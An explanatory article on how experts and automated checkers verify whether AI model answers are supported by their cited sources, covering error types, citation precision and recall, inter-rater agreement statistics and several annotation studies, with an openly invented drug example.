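# Expert checking of facts and citations in AI model outputs: reliability, cost and what it catches

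## What a grounding check asks and the errors it looks for

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer questions with citations. The system searches the web or a collection of documents, writes an answer, and attaches links or references to individual sentences. For the longest answers, called deep research reports, the model searches many sources and can include more than a hundred links. Citations let readers verify the answer, but models also make mistakes in the citations themselves, and invented references have appeared in court filings and conference submissions.

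A grounding check compares such an answer with its sources, claim by claim. A claim is one statement in the answer that can be true or false. It is grounded if the sources that the answer offers for it support it, and any failure of that support is a grounding error. Some checkers are domain experts, people with professional or research training in the subject, such as physicians, lawyers and scientists. Others are trained general assessors, crowd workers or software.

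### Existence, support and truth

A reviewer of a cited claim has to check separately whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a widely used test of whether a source supports a claim. The reviewer puts "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then decides whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. For example, if a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, a reader can affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. The test deliberately does not judge whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues note that judging truth would also require a measure of the source's quality.

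A claim can therefore be supported by its source and still be false. If a model cites a 2005 guideline for a dose that later guidelines have halved, the source is real and the model reports it accurately, but the dose is wrong. A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that was asked about mRNA vaccines and reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, citing an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The figure was roughly right, but the identifier led to a real ophthalmology article that never mentions a vaccine. Someone who only tested whether the link opened would have passed this citation, and so would a physician who only considered whether the number sounded plausible.

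### One sentence and the ways it can fail

Consider the following sentence in an answer to a physician:

> In adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, velatran lowered the two-year risk of stroke by 20% compared with warfarin (Okafor et al., 2019).

Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and warfarin, a blood thinner, are real, but velatran, Okafor and the trial are made up for this example. In the error-free version of the case, Okafor's trial enrolled adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, and 4% of those on velatran had a stroke within two years, compared with 5% of those on warfarin.

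The crudest error is citing a paper that does not exist. Invented references seldom look odd, because each part looks correct by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists the common patterns, including a real journal paired with a title it never published, surnames from the right field recombined into a new author list, and a title that differs from a real paper's by a few words.

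A web link that does not open may once have led to a real page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents produced and found that between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the model. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no record there and had probably never existed. The other dead links had led to real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues regard their figures for invented links as lower bounds, although a real page that the archive never saved would be wrongly counted as invented.

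A milder error is a wrong bibliographic detail. For example, Okafor's trial might exist but have appeared in 2017, not the year cited. The reader can still find the paper with some effort. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a study of chatbots that searched for medical research, 232 of 7,676 citations (3.0%) had an error in the author, year, journal or a similar field, and 23 matched no real publication.

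A citation can also point to a real source on a different subject, as in the vaccine case, where Okafor et al. (2019) is a paper on cataract surgery. This error may be much more common than invented sources, at least in biomedicine. Of 4,863 citations that Jeong examined, only 0.7% led to no record. Among those that led to a real record, a language model used as a judge rated 15.9% as giving the claim no support, and a second model rated 10.6% that way. Both models were given only titles and abstracts, and domain experts have not yet confirmed either figure.

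Partial support is harder to spot. If the answer says "In adults with atrial fibrillation" but leaves out "over 65", every number still matches the paper, yet a physician with a 50-year-old patient would draw a conclusion that the trial never tested. The answer could also misreport the outcome, if the 20% reduction was for strokes and heart attacks combined. The most extreme error is contradiction, where Okafor found more strokes on velatran and the answer reports fewer.

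In other cases the source supports the sentence but is a poor one to cite. The journal may have retracted the paper, or a larger trial in 2024 may have found no difference between the drugs. The answer may also cite the only favourable trial out of five. A support label, which records the reviewer's verdict of full, partial or no support, does not capture these problems. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a statement about inertia that cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the statement, but a physics textbook would be a better source. When they asked annotators to edit the citations in model answers, the annotators left a citation unchanged in 67.8% of their decisions, deleted one as misleading in 6.9%, and added a source for credibility in 6.7%.

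Some faults can't be found by comparing a claim with its cited source. The answer may give the sentence about velatran without a citation, so the reader has no source to check, even though the sentence may well be true. The answer may also omit a relevant finding. If Okafor reported in the same abstract that serious bleeding doubled, an answer that mentions only strokes contains no false claim, and a reviewer checking it claim by claim will find nothing to mark.

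An inference across sources can fail even when each premise is well supported. Okafor shows that velatran did better than warfarin in patients over 65, and a second paper shows that warfarin did better than aspirin in a younger group. The answer cites both and concludes that velatran is better than aspirin for a patient of 50, a comparison neither trial tested. Combining sources can also be valid. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of adding three films' running times to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but to accept it a reviewer has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

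The last class of error is not visible in the text. The model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training and cited Okafor afterwards because the paper fitted. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

### Citation precision and recall

Studies usually summarise the support labels for an answer as two percentages, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit of four AI search engines. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations together fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. A citation that fully supports its claim always counts toward precision. One that partially supports it counts only if the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.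 Liu and colleagues counted these partial citations to avoid penalising a system for assembling a statement from several pages.

Here is an invented answer with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citation | Support label |
|---|---|---|
| Velatran lowered the two-year risk of stroke by 20% compared with warfarin. | Okafor | full |
| | Lindqvist | none (cataract surgery) |
| Patients take it once a day and need no routine blood tests. | Haddad | partial (once a day) |
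| | Mori | partial (no blood tests) |
| Serious bleeding was no more common than with warfarin. | Brandt | partial (bleeding in the brain only) |
| Most patients tolerate the drug well. | none | |

Okafor counts toward precision, and so do Haddad and Mori, which together support the claim about dosing. Lindqvist doesn't count because it is irrelevant. Brandt doesn't count because it supports only part of its claim and no other citation supports the rest. Precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%. Only the claims about stroke and dosing have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

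These numbers depend heavily on conventions. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) judge each claim against each source separately. Under their rule, Haddad and Mori both stay at "partial", and the share of citations with full support drops to one in five. If the reviewer instead splits the dosing sentence into two claims, each with its own citation, Haddad and Mori give full support and recall rises to three claims in five. *ALiiCE* (2024) argues for smaller units like these, since scoring whole sentences can dismiss a citation as redundant when it properly supports one part. Software also distorts the numbers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced the first automatic benchmark for cited answers, used a program that could not detect partial support and so reported lower precision than human evaluators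 did.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat a claim that has no citation. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Xu and colleagues exempt statements that repeat the question, are inferred from earlier sentences in the answer, or draw on the model's general knowledge. These made up 13% of the statements in their sample. The choice changes the denominator of recall: if the fourth claim above had restated the physician's question, Xu and colleagues would leave it out, and recall would be two in three.

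In the original audit, which used answers from early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Those products are now out of date, but anyone planning a check can still use the finding that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. A reader's overall impression is therefore a poor substitute for opening the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes recall as still the standard measure of citation quality and notes that current deep research systems do poorly on it.

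### What an automated checker does

An automated checker is software that carries out the comparison in four steps:

1. Split: it cuts the answer into claims and pairs each claim with its citations.
2. Retrieve: it opens the cited page, or searches for the cited paper in a bibliographic database.
3. Compare: it sets the claim beside the text of the source. The usual tool for this is an LLM judge, a language model with instructions for assigning the support label.
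4. Decide: it turns the result of the comparison into a verdict by a fixed rule.

The same four steps can be used to check only whether a cited work exists. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, and searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication. A language model then scores the match from 0 to 10, and two cut-offs sort the references into exact matches, real papers with wrong details, and inventions. On references that were not used to tune the cut-offs, the tool labelled 88.9% correctly. The references came from physics, and the team had deliberately corrupted about two thirds of them, so the result may not carry over to mistakes that models make unprompted. The tool does not check whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

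An error at one step can cause errors in later ones. Splitting text into claims is difficult because many sentences make no sense alone. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and what date is meant. In Jeong's audit, a bug at this stage reduced about 11% of the claims to fragments of references, which the judge marked as unsupported because they gave it nothing to assess, until Jeong repaired the extraction. Retrieval fails on paywalls and on sites that block automated visitors. Jeong's first pass also mistook temporary refusals by a busy server for missing records, which made it overstate the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

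*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, applied a checker of this type to deep research reports by 14 models on 130 questions. The checker scored each citation on whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. For the eleven commercial models, 94% to 100% of links opened and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic. The share that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim.

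Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, which is a little misleading because it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. The judge fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim, does not contain it, or leaves the matter uncertain. A true claim therefore fails if it cites the wrong page, while a false one can pass by faithfully repeating an error on the page it cites.

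The exact level is also uncertain. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a remark that the model never meant to source can count against the citation. The team also reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it. Fan and colleagues, using a different judge and four commercial systems, found full support for 55% to 71% of claim-source pairs, which is broadly similar. Jeong's much lower error rate, 10.6% to 15.9%, counts only citations with no support at all.

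The gap between the measures seems more reliable than the score on any one of them. In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many search and reading steps a model could take. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17%, while the shares with working links and relevant pages both stayed above 95%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the only other model tested, support fell from 80% to 58%. A reviewer who checked only whether links worked and pages were relevant would have missed the decline in both models.

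### Agreement and kappa

Support labels are judgements, so two careful reviewers may differ. The simplest measure of this is agreement, the share of claims that both label the same way.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **A: unsupported** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same label to 84 + 4 = 88 claims, so agreement is 88%. Much of that would occur by luck. Each reviewer says "supported" 90% of the time. If both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would coincide on "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and on "unsupported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that two reviewers could achieve beyond chance:

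kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.33 is a weak result even though the reviewers agreed on 88 of 100 claims. In the table, at least one reviewer flagged 16 claims as unsupported, but both flagged only 4 of them. When most claims are sound, two reviewers who mark nearly everything "supported" will agree on most claims, even if they disagree about which ones are unsupported. A reviewer who marked all 100 claims "supported" without opening a source would agree with A on 90 of them, two more than B did. Chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would be 0.

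Kappa has a drawback too, because it varies with the share of faults in the batch. If the same two reviewers had again disagreed on 12 claims, split evenly, but agreed that 44 were supported and 44 were unsupported, agreement would still be 88%. Chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa 0.76. A kappa from a batch with few errors is therefore not directly comparable with one from a batch that is half errors, and it helps to see the underlying table.

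Reviewers can have a high kappa and still both be wrong. Jeong's two model judges reached a kappa of 0.755 on a sample of 118 citations, while a preliminary spot check by people without expert training gave values of 0.29 and 0.51. The models may make the same mistakes, or the people may have missed things, and we can't tell which from the kappas alone. To measure how often a reviewer or checker is correct, a study needs a reference standard, which is a set of labels it treats as correct. In this field, those labels usually come from other reviewers.

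## How domain experts carry out a check, step by step

The label a claim receives depends partly on the rules the reviewer works under. Four studies show how much these rules vary. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had people from 32 fields judge answers to questions they had written themselves. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had journalists at public broadcasters rate answers about the news. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of specialist physicians assess answers about hospital records. Xu and colleagues used contracted data professionals, not domain experts, but their study is a useful contrast because the annotators edited the citations before rating them. None of the four tested reviewers under two sets of rules,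 so each rule's effect mostly has to be inferred.

Suppose a cardiologist is checking the invented sentence about velatran:

> In adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, velatran lowered the two-year risk of stroke by 20% compared with warfarin (Okafor et al., 2019).

Okafor's paper, which is also invented, reports that 160 of 4,000 patients on velatran had a stroke within two years, compared with 200 of 4,000 on warfarin. It concludes that velatran "may reduce" the risk of stroke in this age group.

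### Choosing the claims

The cardiologist first needs to know what counts as one claim. She can label the whole sentence as one claim, or split it into four, about the patients, the comparison drug, the two-year period and the size of the reduction. If the answer had only the patients' age wrong, she would find no fully supported claims out of one with the first method. With the second, she would find three out of four and could see which part was wrong.

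Malaviya and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim because smaller claims would have cost considerably more to label. They used software to split the text into sentences, but it sometimes failed on lists and tables, which left a few claims too long to judge easily.

The journalists in the news study rated entire answers. A reviewer who reads the whole answer can notice missing context, but a long answer is more likely to fail because it contains more claims. If 5% of claims are faulty and the faults occur independently, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one fault. Failure rates for answers therefore can't be compared with failure rates for claims.

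### Opening the source and finding the passage

Next the cardiologist opens the link, confirms that it leads to Okafor's paper, and looks for the passage that bears on the claim. Some protocols show the reviewer a passage instead. Malaviya and colleagues used both methods, depending on what the system had returned. Experts who received a passage and a link used only the passage to judge whether the claim was supported. Those who received only a link opened the page, skimmed it and searched for keywords, but did not browse the rest of the site.

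Showing reviewers the passage saves time and means they all read the same text. But it can lead to a wrong verdict on whether the paper as a whole supports the claim. If the passage contains the stroke counts but not the enrolment criteria, the cardiologist has to mark "adults over 65" as unsupported, even though that criterion appears two pages earlier. A reviewer who searches the paper herself can find the criteria, but she may stop at the first matching table and miss a qualification in the discussion.

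A protocol also needs a rule for links that do not open. The experts in *ExpertQA* marked them "N/A". If a study leaves the claims that cite those links out of its percentages, a model that invents web addresses will look better than it should.

Xu and colleagues gave their annotators up to ten passages that the system had retrieved, including those it had not cited. The annotators could therefore see when the model had not cited a better source. An outside reviewer of a commercial product usually can't check this, because these products tend to show only the sources they cite.

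### Comparing population, quantity and wording

The population matches, since Okafor enrolled adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation. The cardiologist has to calculate the quantity from the paper's counts, which show a fall from 5% to 4%, a relative reduction of 20%. The claim fails if the protocol requires the figure itself to appear in the source, but passes if simple inference is allowed. If it passes, the cardiologist may want to note that the absolute difference is only one percentage point.

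Background knowledge raises a similar problem. Malaviya and colleagues let experts assume "certain common sense facts" that the source left out, but what experts consider common sense may be unfamiliar to other readers. One answer in their data recommended calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water. According to the cited passage, alkalis raise pH, but the two compounds it named did not include calcium carbonate. The expert marked the claim as completely supported, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali. An automated checker did not rate it as fully supported. The expert's label is reasonable if the reader knows some chemistry, but the passage alone is not enough to verify the claim. Experts may therefore be more lenient on technical claims than general assessors who follow the same instructions.

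The strength of the wording is harder to compare than the numbers. "Lowered" fairly describes what happened in Okafor's trial, but the paper's conclusion is more cautious. One cardiologist might accept the sentence and another might call it overstated, unless the instructions specify whether to compare it with the data or with the conclusion.

An answer can also repeat its source closely but present an opinion as fact. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, the answer stated as fact that membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, so a reviewer who only looked for matching words would have missed the error. The EBU and BBC treated presenting opinion as fact as a separate kind of fault.

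### Giving the label

With only two labels, a cardiologist who thinks the word "lowered" in a claim is slightly too strong has to either pass or fail the claim. A third label, partial support, lets her record the reservation. The distinction is lost if the researchers later merge partial support with one of the other labels. If 60 of 100 claims have full support, 25 partial and 15 none, the share of supported claims is 60% when partial support counts as failure and 85% when it counts as success.

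With more labels than yes and no, reviewers can also record how sure they are. For factual correctness, Malaviya and colleagues used five labels, from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", with "unsure" in the middle. Experts called just over half of the claims definitely correct. Yet in many fields more than 85% of claims counted as correct, apparently because that figure includes "probably correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts may have lacked the time to be certain, since they were asked to spend no more than two or three minutes verifying each claim.

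Xu and colleagues replaced the support label with a longer procedure:

1. The annotator decides where the sentence came from. Only sentences that draw on the retrieved passages go further.
2. The annotator edits the citations. Each deletion needs a reason: the citation is misleading, worse than another available source, or redundant. Each addition supplies missing evidence, replaces a weaker source or adds credibility.
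3. The annotator rates the original citations from 1 to 5 in light of the edits.

If the system had also retrieved a review that pooled Okafor's trial with four others and reached the same result, the citation to Okafor would still get full marks under a plain support label. But the editing procedure would let the annotator replace Okafor with the review and lower the rating.

Annotators gave a 5 to 62.0% of the sentences they rated and a 1 to 10.3%. Their most frequent change was to add missing evidence, which made up 11.3% of all edit decisions. Xu and colleagues estimated that additions lowered the rating more than deletions did, so annotators evidently minded a missing source more than an unnecessary one. The rating combines support, redundancy and source quality in one number, so someone who sees a 3 needs the list of edits to know what was wrong.

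### Judging the source and writing the reason

The cardiologist then judges whether Okafor's paper is reliable enough to cite. Malaviya and colleagues had experts rate reliability separately from support, and told them that an unreliable page can still support a claim. The lowest of the three reliability ratings was for a source the expert would not trust at work. About 35% of medical claims lacked complete support, and about 51% had sources that the experts did not rate as fully reliable. One system answered a question about breast cancer with evidence from a blog comment.

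When a claim had several sources, the expert could mark the evidence as reliable even if only some of them were, and delete the others when revising the claim. The label therefore describes the best of the evidence, and some of the original links may still lead to poor sources.

The EBU and BBC did not rate a source's credibility separately, so journalists noted such problems in their comments. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini reported jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as evidence. Its link to the segment led instead to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

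Finally, the cardiologist writes down her reason. When a source only partly supported a claim, Malaviya and colleagues required the expert to quote the unsupported phrase and explain what was missing. Here she might quote "lowered" and note that the source has "may reduce". A second reviewer can assess that objection in seconds, but would have to repeat the check if she had written only "partial".

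Most protocols require a reason only for an unfavourable verdict. Yang and colleagues asked physicians to explain each "disagree" on questions about a patient's record, and the journalists had to describe only the problems they rated as significant. This saves effort, but it makes approval the quickest option for a tired reviewer. Researchers can test whether reviewers approve too readily by secretly adding claims with known errors to the batch.

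### Blinding and settling disputes

Reviewers who know which model wrote an answer may let its reputation influence their judgement. Yang and colleagues converted the answers of seven models to plain text, gave each model a code, and shuffled the order for every case. This removes logos and layout, but a physician who uses one of the models daily might still recognise its style.

The physicians also worked without seeing each other's verdicts. The study covered 50 patient records from 14 specialties, and two specialists in the relevant field assessed each answer. They graded diagnoses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and marked answers to questions about the record "agree" or "disagree". Agreement between the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for the diagnoses and 0.85 for the record questions.

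These values are high, but the task was narrower than an open-ended citation check. Before the models were scored, specialists had reviewed the records, set aside three flawed admission notes, and agreed on the correct diagnosis for each of the other 47. The reviewers could then compare each answer with a fixed diagnosis or a discharge summary. Two cardiologists could more easily disagree if they had to find the right passage in a long paper and decide whether "lowered" is too strong.

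Suppose one cardiologist marks the velatran sentence as fully supported and another marks it as partially supported. A third could cast the deciding vote. This is simple, but nobody has to explain their rating, and a lone reviewer who has found a real error is outvoted. Averaging can also hide a lone reviewer's objection. Xu and colleagues averaged three blind ratings for each sentence, so ratings of 5, 5 and 2 would become a 4, which is "good" on their scale. Their annotators agreed fairly well on the ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two reviewers. It was 0.980 for judgments of where a sentence had come from.

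When their physicians disagreed, Yang and colleagues had them search PubMed and the clinical reference service UpToDate, then reach a consensus with a third, senior physician from the same specialty. A search can turn up evidence that both reviewers missed, and a discussion gives a lone objector the chance to persuade the others, but junior staff may defer to the senior physician. Adjudication also cannot correct errors that both reviewers make, because it happens only when they disagree.

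Two researchers on the team, not the specialist pairs, checked the references. They looked for each cited work and, if it existed, compared it with the claim. Of 600 references, 336 (56.0%) did not exist. Another 51, about 19% of those that existed, did not match the claim. The models produced these references when asked to write convincing disinformation, so the rates do not describe ordinary medical answers. Comparing a claim with its source cannot show that a mismatch was intentional, although Yang and colleagues call the mismatches "deliberate misattribution".

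### Experts judging answers to their own questions

For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each had formal education and at least three years of work experience in their field. The paper gives the number of experts as 484 in some places and 524 in another. The experts wrote 2,177 questions based on their work or curiosity, and at least two of each person's five questions had to describe a hypothetical scenario.

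Six systems from 2023 supplied the answers, most of them built on GPT-4. The experts first rated the usefulness of the whole answer, then labelled each claim in several ways:

| Question about the claim | Labels |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence support it? | complete, partial, incomplete, missing, N/A |
| Is every word correct? | definitely correct, probably correct, unsure, likely incorrect, definitely incorrect |
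| Is it relevant to the question? | very relevant, a bit relevant, not too important, uninformative |
| Is the source reliable? | reliable, somewhat reliable, not reliable at all |
| Does it need a citation? | yes, no |

After labelling a claim, the expert rewrote it so that it was correct and its references supported it. The expert could remove bad evidence without finding a replacement.

The separate labels are useful because a system can do well on one and badly on another. When GPT-4 answered without searching, experts found 87% to 89% of its answers useful. It cited plausible websites, such as nih.gov for medical claims, but more than 60% of the time the page's content was unrelated to the claim. Experts found a smaller share of answers useful (73% to 80%) when systems searched first. Those answers had more complete support, though 18% of the claims that needed a citation had none.

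Only one expert labelled each answer, so we can't tell how often another expert in the same field would have disagreed with a claim's label. The person who wrote a question knows what a useful answer would contain, but may not know whether the answer is right if they asked out of curiosity.

Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels themselves for 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, and for most of the properties they agreed with more than 85% of the labels. They recorded only whether they agreed with each existing label, which is weaker evidence than labelling the claims afresh, because a reviewer who sees a plausible verdict is likely to accept it. Later researchers have re-checked some of the labels.

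### Journalists judging news answers

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions included "What does NATO do?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to these core questions and 353 to additional local ones.

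For each criterion, the journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant produced it, so that later events would not count against it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, bringing the total to 23 sets of ratings.

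| Criterion | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Support from sources | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Sufficient context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% to 67% |

If minor issues are included, 81% of the answers had a problem. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini's rate was 72%. This rate includes answers with no direct link to a source, so it does not measure how often a cited page failed to support a claim. The assistants have changed since then, and the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

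To keep ratings consistent across newsrooms, the central team supplied written and video briefings, definitions of each rating, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant". After the rating was done, project staff at each broadcaster checked whether every significant issue had clear evidence and the correct category. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist where necessary. The central team then reviewed the data further.

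This review was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding missed errors. Staff reviewed the significant issues journalists had reported, but the EBU and BBC do not describe a similar review of the answers rated as sound. The 45% could therefore be too low if journalists overlooked problems. It could also be too high if they were especially strict about how the assistants treated their own reporting. Hiding the assistant's name would not prevent this.

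Failure rates varied more between newsrooms than chance would explain. Each set contained about 120 core answers. If every set had the same underlying failure rate of 45%, and answers failed independently, we would expect the 23 results to fall between roughly 36% and 54%. They ranged from 26% to 67%. The EBU and BBC suggest that the assistants' command of each language and the availability of sources may explain some of this variation, and accept that journalists probably also applied the scale differently.

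The comparison over time partly avoids this problem because it stays within one organisation. At the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, although the questions had changed. The study does not report that any answers were rated twice for the comparison between newsrooms. The BBC, CBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle all worked in English, so they could have rated a batch of one another's answers to see how much of the difference between newsrooms came from the journalists.

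## Repeated-rating studies: how often reviewers agree

In a repeated-rating study, several experts label the same items separately, so any difference in the labels has to come from the people or the instructions. Researchers also compare how often the experts agree with each other with how often a software checker agrees with them. If the rates are similar, replacing the experts with the software seems reasonable, but the comparison is easy to get wrong.

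### Three doctors and an automated checker

SourceCheckup is an automated checker for medical answers that uses GPT-4 as its judge. Wu, Wu and colleagues ran it on more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), then extended the audit to 58,000 pairs in the journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025).

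The audit's accuracy depends on GPT-4's verdicts, so three US-licensed doctors reviewed 284 of the pairs for the 2024 preprint. These pairs came from answers to 72 questions, and the two possible labels were "supported" and "not supported". The table gives the share of pairs for which the row's label matched the column's.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Majority of the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
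| Doctor 1 | | 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Doctor 2 | 88% | | 85% | 95% |
| Doctor 3 | 83% | 85% | | 90% |
| Checker | 85% | 88% | 81% | 88% |

On average, two doctors agreed on 85.2% of pairs, while the checker matched the majority on 88.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the checker performs as well as experts. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), four members of the team call it "surprisingly reliable" because it agreed with the consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

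These two percentages measure different things. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than a single doctor's judgment. For a fair comparison, we need to know how often a fourth doctor, who had no vote, would have matched the majority.

Nobody recruited a fourth doctor, but we can estimate the answer if we assume that all doctors are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Let p be the probability that a doctor gives the right label. With only two labels, two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

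p² + (1 − p)² = 0.852, so p ≈ 0.92

The majority is right when all three doctors are right, or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.982

A fourth doctor matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.982 + 0.08 × 0.018 ≈ 0.90

The checker matched it on 88.0% of pairs. If q is the checker's accuracy, then:

0.982q + 0.018(1 − q) = 0.880, so q ≈ 0.89

On these assumptions, a doctor is right about 92% of the time and the checker about 89%, the reverse of the ranking the published percentages seem to imply. But the gap is small, and with 284 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the checker's 88% runs from 85% to 92%, which includes the 90% we would expect from a fourth doctor. The data are compatible with a checker that is as good as a doctor or slightly worse.

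The checker agreed with the individual doctors on 85%, 88% and 81% of pairs, an average of just under 85%. The doctors agreed with each other about as often, so replacing one of them with the checker would hardly have changed the level of agreement.

### Which assumptions may fail

The assumption that the doctors are equally accurate is the least worrying one. If we let their accuracy differ, the three pairwise agreement figures are enough to solve for each doctor's accuracy, giving roughly 92%, 95% and 89%. The checker would then be about as accurate as the least accurate doctor.

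It is more doubtful that the doctors' ratings were independent. Doctors with similar training may misread an ambiguous passage in the same way, and so agree more often than their accuracy warrants. They also appear to have seen the checker's verdict before giving their own, since Wu and colleagues describe them as scoring whether GPT-4's decision was correct. Seeing the same verdict could have raised all three doctors' agreement with the checker and with each other.

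The model also rests on the assumption that doctors are equally good at recognising supported and unsupported claims. A reviewer who approves nearly everything can be accurate on supported claims but poor on unsupported ones, and a single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

Wu and colleagues ran further tests, but the results were inconclusive. They found no statistically significant difference between the checker's labels and the consensus (p = 0.21). However, their test compared averages, so a checker that wrongly passed 20 claims and wrongly failed 20 others would show no difference at all. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the checker had rejected and confirmed 105 of the rejections. The checker therefore raised few false alarms, but the sample included no pairs it had passed, so it could not show how many errors the checker missed. To see whether GPT-4 favoured its own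 answers, they also tested 100 pairs from another model, Claude v2.1. Agreement with the doctors was 89%, almost the same as before.

### Agreement on the claims that matter

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for a similar tool, VeriFact, which checks summaries of a hospital stay against the patient's own records. They tested it on 13,290 statements from summaries for 100 patients. A language model wrote some of the summaries, and the patients' doctors wrote the others. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

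The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. VeriFact matched the reference standard, a majority vote with adjudication, on up to 92.7% of statements, though HLTH (2026), a trade publication, reports 93.2%. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that the tool "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check text against a record. But applying the earlier arithmetic to the 88.5% figure gives an estimate that a clinician would match the majority on about 93% of statements even if they had no vote in it. Allowing for a third label barely changes the estimate. This evidence suggests that VeriFact agrees with the majority about as often as another clinician would.

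The more important result concerns the statements that somebody doubted.

| Text and unit | Agreement on all statements | Agreement where at least one clinician chose "Not Supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summary, short claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Model's summary, whole sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Doctor's summary, short claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Doctor's summary, whole sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

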